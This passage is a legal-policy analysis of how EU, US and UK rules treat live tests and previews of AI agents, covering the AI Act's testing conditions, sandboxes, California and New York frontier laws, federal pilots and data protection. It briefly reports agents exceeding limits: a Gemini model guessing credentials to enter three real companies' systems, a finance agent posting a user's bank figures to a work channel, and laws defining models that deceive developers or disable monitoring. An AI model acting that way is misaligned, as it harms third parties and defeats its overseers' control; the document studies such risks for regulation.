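The responsible authority is less clear when a developer builds the agent on its own general-purpose model. The European Union's Digital Omnibus makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most such systems. Developers report serious incidents with these systems to the AI Office, but Article 60 still requires them to send their testing plans to the national authority. A recital in the Omnibus gives the AI Office the same role as a market surveillance authority, so the AI Office would probably approve the plan, but a developer should ask both the AI Office and the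 national authority.

### Can anyone reverse a rejection?

The last condition in Article 60(4) is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". This is easy to meet if the system only scores applicants, because the recruiter can ignore or delete the score, but much harder if the agent acts on the score.

The developer's best argument is that a rejection email only communicates a decision, which the employer can reverse by inviting the applicant after all. This argument works if the employer writes the next day, but not once the employer has filled the job or the applicant has accepted a worse one elsewhere. The word "effectively" suggests that a reversal has to make a practical difference.

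The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) lists "content" among a system's outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, but the reversibility condition omits content. A developer could therefore argue that emails are content and fall outside the condition. A court would probably not accept this argument for rejection emails, since they put a decision into effect. The argument is stronger for an email that only asks for a missing certificate.

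| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | How the test could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank applications | Yes, if nobody has relied on the ranking | Hide the ranking until recruiters have decided |
| Ask for a missing document | Not the email, but the employer can accept the document late | Let recruiters extend the deadline |
| Send a rejection | Only while the job is open | Hold the email for review, and keep the job open afterwards |
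| Delete a rejected application | Only from a copy | Turn off deletion during the test |
| Contact a referee | No | Leave this to recruiters |

Contacting referees is the most dangerous of these actions. If a referee is the applicant's current manager, the email reveals that the applicant is looking for another job, and no later message can undo that.

### Shadow runs and delayed sending

A shadow run is the safest way to meet the reversibility condition. Recruiters decide as usual without seeing the agent's rankings or draft rejections, so the employer disregards every decision the agent makes. But the developer does not learn how applicants respond to the agent's requests for documents, or whether the agent handles their replies correctly.

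Delayed sending allows a more realistic test. Suppose the agent rejects 80% of its 700 applicants, or 560 people, and the software holds each rejection for ten days. A recruiter who spends five minutes reviewing each one would need about 47 hours over the three months. Checking a random sample of 100 would be quicker, but even if the recruiter found no mistakes, by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 17 wrongful rejections.

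The delay helps only if someone uses it to review the rejections, and applicants cannot challenge a rejection they have not received. The employer should therefore also keep each job open for perhaps two weeks after sending rejections, so that a successful challenge could still lead to an interview.

The time limit makes it hard to measure rare mistakes with only one employer. To show that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than one in 1,000 of the people it turns down, the developer would need about 3,000 rejections without a mistake. At 560 rejections every three months, that would take about 16 months, but the test can last at most 12, even with the extension. The developer could add a second employer, but if that employer were in another EU country, the authority there would also have to approve the plan.

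### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses listed in Annex III, to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It also postponed several deadlines.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| At least one national sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
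| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The testing rules were not postponed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions on testing and sandboxes began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The delay reduces the benefit of following Article 60. If the developer released its recruitment agent now, it would not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that even then, the requirements would apply to a system already on the market only if the developer substantially modified it after that date. According to a recital in the Omnibus, one lawfully released unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model if the design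 does not change.

A developer might therefore prefer releasing an agent early to running a test that does not count as a release. That advantage may not last, because developers update agents so often that an update could easily count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### The condition missing from Article 60a

The Omnibus also added Article 60a for products such as cars, aircraft and machinery, whose AI requirements come mainly from other EU laws. Each country can decide whether to allow real-world tests of these products. A country that allows them must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission before using it. The developer must agree a plan with the relevant authority, so a lack of reply from the authority does not count as approval.

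Article 60a does not require national frameworks to include the registration or reversibility conditions in Article 60(4). Frameworks must include conditions (d) to (j), as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* shows, but registration is condition (c) and reversibility is condition (k). The recital on Article 60a does not explain either omission. One plausible reason for leaving out reversibility is that nobody can undo a car's braking after it has happened. Frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and a country could add a reversibility condition.

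The omission creates a minor inconsistency. Article 60a still requires consent under Article 61, which includes telling participants how to request a reversal and giving them the test's identification number. But a framework under Article 60a does not have to make reversal possible or require the registration that provides the number.

The Omnibus also did not add Article 60a to the definition that prevents a test from counting as a release. This omission may have little effect, because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products. The recruitment agent remains subject to Article 60 and its reversibility condition.

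### What a sandbox adds

The EU AI Act defines a sandbox as a "controlled framework" set up by an authority, in which developers can work on an innovative system for a limited time under supervision (quoted in European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). The developer and the authority agree on a plan, which can include real-world testing. If it does, *Article 58* requires them to specifically agree on the terms and safeguards for the test.

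EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that sandboxes are voluntary and not limited to high-risk systems. The mail assistant's developer could therefore apply for one, although it cannot use Article 60 to test the assistant. A sandbox could also suit agents that take some irreversible actions, because the authority can agree safeguards for a particular agent. Article 60's conditions apply to tests outside sandboxes, but a sandbox authority would probably still ask how the developer planned to reverse mistakes.

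Under Article 57(12), authorities cannot fine a developer for breaking the AI Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith, but the developer must still pay for any damage it causes. Developers in a sandbox also still need a legal basis for using personal data, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) stressed in its comments on the Commission's draft sandbox rules. The EDPS also notes that the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend work that threatens fundamental rights.

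The Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, and smaller companies get priority. On 4 December 2026, EU countries agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are only a recommendation.

### Has anyone tested an agent under these rules?

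There seems to be no published example of an agent tested under Article 60 or in an AI Act sandbox, though such tests may have taken place, since some are recorded in the non-public part of the database. In September 2026, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described much of the system as "designed but not yet operational". Countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and the Commission had not adopted the detailed sandbox rules by April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

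### Do the conditions suit agents?

The conditions work best for a system that produces one result about one person, but an agent may take a series of steps that depend on each other. Suppose the recruitment agent asks an applicant for a certificate, misses the reply because it came from a different address, marks the application as incomplete and sends a rejection. Reversing only the rejection would leave the application marked as incomplete, and the agent could reject it again. The developer would also have to undo each earlier step that contributed to the mistake.

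Consent is also a problem, because an agent can affect people who are not participants. The Act defines the subjects of a test as people who participate in it, which probably includes the applicants but not the referees. An agent can also affect people outside the group described in the test plan. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google Gemini model guessed credentials and accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. This was not an Article 60 test, but it shows that writing limits into a plan does not enforce them.

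Another weakness is that Article 60 does not specify when a change to the agent requires a new plan. If the developer replaced the model or added a tool in the fourth month, the agent in use would be quite different from what the authority approved.

The reversibility requirement is the best defence of the conditions because it rules out the most dangerous tests. A developer that cannot find a way to reverse an action probably should not let an unfinished agent take that action on a stranger. The word "decisions" is broad enough to include an agent's choice to send an email or delete a file. On that reading, the condition applies to each step an agent takes, and the developer must delay, limit or switch off the steps that nobody could undo.

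That reading seems sensible, but the text does not clearly require it, and lawmakers did not settle the question when they amended Article 60 in 2026. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. Sandboxes may eventually lead to clearer wording, because authorities must report what they learn from them and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.

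## How do US and UK rules separate tests and pilots from deployment?

Neither the US nor the UK has a general procedure, like the EU AI Act's, for testing AI on real people. In California and New York, whether a test counts as deployment depends on why the developer gave outsiders access to the model. US federal agencies can run pilots with fewer safeguards if the pilots are small and short. The UK's financial regulator supports live tests but does not relax its rules for them. Most previews of a mail or file agent would fall outside all of these schemes and be governed mainly by consumer and data protection law.

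### California's definition of "deploy"

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition excludes access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model.

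SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and it applies to whoever trained the model. If the mail assistant's developer licenses a finished model from another company, the law probably places no obligations on it. It is less clear whether the law covers a developer that further trains someone else's frontier model, because the count of operations includes the original training as well as later changes.

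Suppose instead that the developer trained its own frontier model and the 1,000 volunteers are the first outsiders to use it. They are third parties, so the preview is a deployment unless its primary purpose is development or evaluation. The word "primary" suggests that the exception can still apply when the preview has a second purpose, such as attracting early customers. But SB 53 does not specify how to determine which purpose is primary.

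One reasonable way to judge the preview's primary purpose is to look at how the developer runs it. The mail assistant's preview is free, ends after 14 days and has a pass mark the developer set beforehand, so its primary purpose is plausibly evaluation. That would be much less plausible if the developer charged for access, kept renewing the preview and measured very little.

The exception is also worded more narrowly than many developers might expect, because it covers evaluating the *model*. Read literally, it would not cover a preview that tests whether volunteers understand the approval screen, even if everyone involved considered it a test, because that preview evaluates the product built around the model.

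OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 had both a commercial and a testing purpose. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) listed prices for the models, and OpenAI gave selected partners access through Codex and its API, which looks like ordinary commercial supply. But OpenAI also expected its safeguards to block some legitimate work, and said finding this out was "part of what the preview is designed to test". The commercial purpose seems at least as strong as the testing one, so it is safer to treat the models as deployed in June.

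Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. OpenAI published a system card with the preview, so it had little reason to dispute whether the preview counted as deployment.

Classification generally has modest consequences under California's SB 53. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require approval of the model or consent from testers. A developer that is unsure of the classification can simply publish the report, whereas a wrong classification under the EU's testing rules could leave a developer without protections it was relying on.

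### New York's RAISE Act

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of "deploy" as SB 53, with the same exception, so a preview with mixed purposes will raise the same question in both states.

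| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Summaries of risk from staff use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
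| Register of large developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A large developer in California can switch from quarterly summaries to, for example, half-yearly ones by notifying the state in writing. It could then use a new agent internally for months before the state received anything. New York officials could refuse that schedule.

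New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements later, which the law firm Davis Polk lists among the main differences between the two laws. Davis Polk also notes that a December 2025 presidential order raised the possibility of federal lawsuits against state AI laws, so either law could still change.

### How the state laws reach staff use

The EU AI Act may cover staff use through its definition of putting a system into service. The two state laws address it more directly, by imposing separate duties on large developers for internal use. Giving employees a model is not deployment under these laws, because employees are not third parties in the ordinary sense.

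A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used by staff will get around the company's oversight. The developer sends the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A report of a critical safety incident must include whether the incident involved internal use.

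The definition of a critical safety incident separates tests from real use. It includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes such deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer might therefore have 15 days to report a model that disabled its monitoring while helping employees with their work, but would not have to report the same behavior in a controlled test designed to elicit it. Whether the developer deliberately created the situation seems a better dividing line than whether the model has been released.

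The bar for reporting is high, though. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines during staff use, an employee may have lost work. The incident would almost certainly not have been reportable, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI's account does not suggest that the model was trying to deceive the company.

### Three gaps in the rules for staff use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these two laws with the EU AI Act and a US congressional bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It identifies three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

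The scope of the rules is often unclear; for example, neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the results. If fifty employees let a mail agent handle their correspondence for ten days, they might or might not be using its model extensively.

Assessments also tend to happen at fixed points, while internal systems change continually. A company can retrain a model on its own code or connect it to new tools without a release that would prompt a new review. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily in February. By March, the system may have very different abilities, even though the company considered each change too small to report.

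The last gap is that regulators lack information. Customers and journalists notice problems with a public product, but outsiders usually cannot see a product used only inside a company. Regulators may therefore need information to show that a system falls under their authority before they have the power to demand that information.

| Law | Is staff use covered? | What prompts a new assessment or report? | What can regulators find out? |
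|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably | A material change in the model, as judged by its provider | General policies and serious incidents; detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined | Regular summaries, a yearly review and the developer's own criteria | Summaries, incidents and whistleblowers' reports, but not the underlying data |
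| RAISE Act | Yes, with the same problem, and only for models with a link to New York | The same as in California | Summaries, incidents and the names of large developers, but not a list of their systems |
| US federal bill | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release | Mainly an outside release | Code, data and models on request, if officials know whom to ask |

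The comparison dates from January 2026, and its federal entry describes a proposal. Kwon and Casper argue persuasively that independent checks are lacking. Under both state laws, officials receive a company's summary of its own assessment and have no established way to verify it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing.

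Their claim that internal use produces no outside signals is a little too strong. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI published findings from its monitoring of staff use, including the deleted machines. But OpenAI chose what to include, and another company could have published nothing.

### Why most mail and file agents fall outside

Both state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

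The mail assistant's preview falls far below this threshold. SB 53 counts intangible property, so lost data might qualify, but the assistant would have to cause an average loss of $1 million for each of the 1,000 volunteers. After general release to ten million users, the average loss would need to be only $100, which a faulty update could conceivably cause. Even then, mistaking letters for newsletters would probably not count as a crime or as evading control.

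A developer that trained the underlying frontier model would still have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model. But neither law limits how many messages an agent may delete or requires anyone to test whether users can recover deleted messages. The threshold makes sense for laws about disasters, but it excludes the harms that previews of personal agents are most likely to cause.

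### The federal government's rule for its own pilots

The clearest US rule on pilots applies only to federal agencies. It is in a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Pilots are exempt from these safeguards on four conditions:

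- The pilot has a limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the usual safeguards where practicable.

The exemption covers all seven minimum safeguards. An agency running a pilot does not strictly have to test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators or provide human oversight. It also does not have to offer people a human review of the AI's decisions or a way to give feedback.

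An exemption is reasonable for some of these. An agency cannot measure a system's real-world benefits before trying it, so a full impact assessment might have to wait. Reduced monitoring seems much harder to justify, since an agency will learn little from a pilot it does not monitor. The fourth condition should prevent the worst cases, but the agency largely decides what is practicable.

Suppose an agency tries out an agent that decides claims for housing benefits. The memorandum presumes that this use is high-impact. A pilot could run without the appeal process that the memorandum would otherwise require, although other laws might still give claimants a right to appeal. The right to opt out covers people who "may interact with the AI", so it might not cover claimants whose files go to the agent but who never interact with it.

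These conditions are much looser than the EU's conditions for high-risk tests. The US memorandum does not limit how long a pilot can last or how many people it can involve, and its pilot conditions do not mention reversibility.

An agency may also find it easier to call a system a pilot than to request a waiver. To waive a safeguard for a finished system, the chief AI officer must write a risk-based justification, report it to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. The pilot exemption requires only a certification, which the agency tracks. Agencies must still list their pilots in an annual inventory. For that inventory, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) treats a pilot as a kind of deployment, defining it as a use that "has been deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity".

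The memorandum still appears to apply. OMB's April 2026 reporting guidance refers agencies to it for pilots. In October, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had added provisions on sharing AI that match the memorandum.

The same policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but critics told Wilkinson that an officer could easily find a justification. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date.

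### The government's part in the GPT-5.6 preview

For private companies, the federal government has relied on requests. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to create a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

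OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. The government was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, so it asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of partners. OpenAI sent the names of proposed customers to officials, who gave feedback. The company described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

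It is debatable how voluntary this was. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics like Ball have a good point about predictability, because a company whose customer is rejected has no published criteria to consult and no clear way to appeal.

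Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that general release would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The government finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that even the range of models it covers was unclear. By then, the White House had also announced another executive order and an agreement with the industry. The vice president presented them as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

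This process controls who can use a powerful model, which is a sensible response to the fear of hackers. It does much less to prevent accidents, such as the file deletions that users reported after the general release, because trusted partners can lose files as easily as other users.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

California has regulated live tests of self-driving cars for more than a decade. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. It can also return a company to an earlier stage by suspending permits. In October 2023, after a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the department suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver.

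Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta" did not go through these stages. Tesla treated it as driver assistance because a human had to supervise the car at all times, and ordinary customers used it on public roads without a testing permit. Federal safety law still applied to the beta. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars after the US road safety regulator found that the software could behave dangerously at junctions, for example by not stopping completely at stop signs. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update.

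Two lessons carry over to agents. A regulator can treat software as defective even if its maker calls it unfinished, and a risky test can fall outside the rules designed for it if the developer promises human supervision. A mail agent that asks for approval before each deletion also depends on human supervision, but many users approve almost everything.

Other parts of the car precedent are less useful for agents. A permit system for cars works partly because each car has a registration number and crashes usually leave visible evidence. A developer can give a new agent to a million people overnight, and many of them may not notice for months that a letter is missing. A software update can help prevent a car's next dangerous turn, but it doesn't undo an agent's past mistakes, such as deleting or sending messages. Permits for every agent would probably be excessive, since many can do little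 harm, but requiring separate permission for each increase in autonomy would suit agents that can make payments or send messages to strangers.

### The UK's live testing scheme for financial firms

The UK relies mainly on existing regulators and laws to govern AI. Its closest equivalent to an official scheme for live tests is AI Live Testing, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in 2025 for financial firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers or in real markets. The first participants, announced that December, included Monzo, NatWest, Santander and Scottish Widows. Firms at an earlier stage can experiment in a separate FCA sandbox, so the FCA distinguishes between controlled and live tests much as engineers do.

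In AI Live Testing, firms discuss with the FCA how they evaluate a system, who is responsible for it and how they monitor its effects on customers. Advai, an AI testing company, provides technical support. The FCA does not certify the system, and firms get no exemption from its rules. For example, a bank in the scheme must still follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

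The scheme is open to different kinds of AI, and taking actions does not by itself exclude an agent. A bank could in principle propose an agent that moves a customer's savings between accounts. The developer of the mail assistant could not join with its current product, because the scheme is for financial services.

Customers keep their normal protections during a test under the FCA's approach, which is an advantage over the US rule for federal pilots. Its weakness is that firms apply voluntarily. Careful banks are more likely than careless ones to invite the regulator to examine an unfinished agent, so the riskiest tests may take place outside the scheme.

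### When a developer overstates a preview's safety

Consumer law applies to previews of any size, including those far below the thresholds in SB 53. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them.

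The FTC applied this to AI in 2024, when it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning would apply to an untested claim about an agent's safety, although the case did not involve a preview.

Suppose the developer of the mail assistant advertises that it "never deletes anything important". Its evidence is 3,000 test runs on invented mailboxes with no wrongful deletions, a result compatible with a wrongful deletion in one of every 1,000 tasks. The developer could honestly report that result and explain that real mailboxes may be different, but it could not reasonably promise "never". A small "preview" label beside the promise would probably not correct the impression.

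Under US law, a practice can also be unfair without a false claim. To be unfair, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A clear warning helps the developer because volunteers who understand a risk can decide not to join. It helps less if it omits something volunteers need to know, such as that the assistant can empty the trash.

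The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 similarly bans misleading statements and the omission of important information. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also ban misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, their own safety frameworks. A false claim that the assistant cannot delete letters would not break either law.

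Consumer law has its own limits as a control on live tests. Authorities usually act after people have complained, and a 14-day preview may be over before an investigation begins. The law also works best against developers that make specific claims. A developer that describes its preview vaguely, promises nothing and warns of possible mistakes is much harder to act against, even if its agent is more dangerous.

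## What is owed to the people whose data is used in a live test?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for tests. A developer that runs a live test on real people's messages needs a legal basis for using them. It must also use no more data than the test requires, keep the messages secure and delete its copies afterwards. It owes these duties to everyone in the data, including people who have never heard of the test. Volunteers can consent for themselves, but not for the people who write to them.

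### Is there an exemption for testing?

Data protection law still applies to tests that fall under the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing. The GDPR has some lighter rules for scientific research, but a product test will rarely qualify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of EU data protection authorities, uses six factors to recognise such research, according to Europrivacy, a certification scheme that reposts the Board's news. They include independence, verifiable results and a potential contribution to scientific knowledge. A developer testing whether its own mail assistant is ready to sell would have trouble showing independence.

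The GDPR also excludes purely personal or household activities. That could exempt a volunteer who uses the assistant for family mail, but not the company that supplies it. In a preliminary statement on smart glasses, also reposted by Europrivacy, the EDPB treats someone who films friends for private purposes as outside the GDPR. It considers someone who wears the glasses for professional work a controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. By analogy, a freelance designer who lets the mail assistant handle clients' messages would also have legal duties.

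The UK has its own version of the GDPR, with similar principles. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. According to one part of it, *Data protection and privacy risks*, organisations need a clear purpose for the information an agent uses, including during development. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance, but it is a good indication of how the regulator thinks.

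### The forgotten test database

The best-known enforcement case about testing involves Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a technical problem in April 2018, Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for tests, according to the legal publisher Lexxion. It did not delete the copy after the tests. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, got into the database and told the company.

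Digi notified the Hungarian regulator within 72 hours, repaired the flaw and deleted the database, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The regulator still fined the company 100 million forints (about €280,000) in May 2020 for inadequate security and for its handling of the copy, according to GALA's *To Copy, or Not To Copy, That Is the Question*.

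Digi challenged the decision, and a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR. The Court ruled in *Case C-77/21* (2022) that a company may copy customer data into a test database if the test is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. Fixing faults that could disrupt customers' service had a clear link to their contracts. But the company could not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs required.

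This ruling would help an email provider that replays its customers' mail to repair a fault in its own service, but it would help the developer of a new mail assistant much less. The accountant wrote those letters to give tax advice and would hardly expect a software company to use them to measure deletion errors.

Digi's test involved no agent and no live accounts. A live test of an agent creates more copies of users' data, such as search indexes, logs, and samples for people to grade, and any of them could be left undeleted after the test, as Digi's database was. The developer should set a deletion date for each copy before the test begins.

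### Duties before the first mailbox

The developer first has to work out its role. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a company that supplies an agent as a service is normally a processor for the organisation that uses it. If a clinic joined the mail assistant's preview, the clinic would be the controller of its patients' data, and it would need a contract with the developer setting out what the developer may do.

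But the developer also becomes a controller when it uses the same messages for its own purposes, such as measuring error rates or training a model. A live test nearly always has such a purpose, so the developer cannot leave all the duties to the clinic. When the participants are private volunteers, the developer may be the only controller.

Each purpose needs a legal basis. For tasks that volunteers request, the developer could rely on its contract with them or on their consent. It has no contract with the accountant and no consent from them, so it would probably have to rely on legitimate interests. The AEPD breaks this basis into three steps: identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. The developer has a genuine interest in finding faults before release. It would have more trouble showing that the processing is necessary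 if invented mail could reveal the same faults.

Health information is harder to use lawfully, because the GDPR requires an additional condition for it, and legitimate interests is not one. The ICO warns that an agent may use or infer such information even when its task has nothing to do with health. A volunteer can give explicit consent for their own medical letters, but not for an email in which their sister describes her diagnosis. The developer may have no suitable condition for storing her email in its logs. The safest course is to filter out such emails before the agent reads them, although a filter will miss some.

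The stated purpose also has to be specific. The ICO cautions against purposes broad enough to include every possible operation, and "improving our products" would cover almost anything. A purpose such as "measuring how often the assistant deletes wanted mail, from samples we keep for 30 days" gives volunteers a specific commitment they can hold the developer to.

A specific purpose makes it easier to decide how much data the test needs. In the AEPD's example, an agent has to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person without accessing everyone else's data. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

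Suppose the mail assistant has to open 20 different messages for each of a volunteer's 280 tasks. It would open 5,600 of the 40,000 messages in the mailbox, or 14%. If the developer copied every mailbox into a search index at the start, the index would contain 34.4 million messages that no task needed. Searching on the mail server might be slower, but it would avoid most of those copies.

For security, the AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum, meaning that an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic actions. The guide gives an agent that answers email automatically as an example of what to avoid. The mail assistant also combines all three, so the developer would have to remove one or have a person supervise its actions. Read strictly, the rule would even prevent the assistant from moving newsletters to a holding folder without approval.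 That seems excessive for a move anyone can undo, but the rule is sensible for sending email.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The AEPD does not think every use of an agent meets that threshold, but a test on 40 million private messages, some of them medical and most from people who know nothing about the test, very probably does. If the assessment finds a high risk that the developer cannot reduce, the developer must consult the data protection authority before starting, even if the test has internal sign-off.

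### One "Allow" button, four permissions

A volunteer usually connects a mailbox by clicking a button marked "Allow", but the test involves at least four separate permissions.

| Permission | What the volunteer should be able to decide | What should still work after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an account | Which mailbox or folders the assistant can read, and for how long | Tasks in other accounts |
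| Take an action | Whether it may delete these messages or send this email | Searching and drafting |
| Keep logs and copies | What the developer stores, who can read it and when it is deleted | The assistant, with only the records needed for safety |
| Train on the data | Whether messages or logs may be used to improve a model | The whole test |

Mixing up the first two can be embarrassing. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Heaton (2026) recounts how Shane Mac, the head of a software company, gave a personal finance agent read-only access to his bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". It posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could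 post there too. Read-only access protected his money but did not stop the agent from sharing the figures.

Explaining each use of data separately helps people see how the uses differ. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), for instance, has separate headings for connected apps, screen automation and shopping. Volunteers also need a separate control for each use, because understanding the uses is little help if they can only accept or refuse them all.

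Consent to take part in a test is different from consent under the GDPR. Volunteers who join a test accept the inconvenience of an unfinished product, and Article 61 of the AI Act covers this kind of informed consent. GDPR consent permits a particular use of personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. If volunteers can join only by agreeing to have their data used for training, their consent to that use is probably not freely given, since the test could run without it.

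An agent can also make it unclear whether the user consented by clicking "Allow" itself. The AEPD warns that agents might consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. The mail assistant should therefore stop and ask the user whenever a website requests consent.

### What testers reported about Instinct

Instinct is an invite-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. It connects to accounts such as email and calendars to carry out tasks such as booking flights. On 24 August 2026 TechCrunch published complaints from early testers, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Each of the main incidents was reported by one tester.

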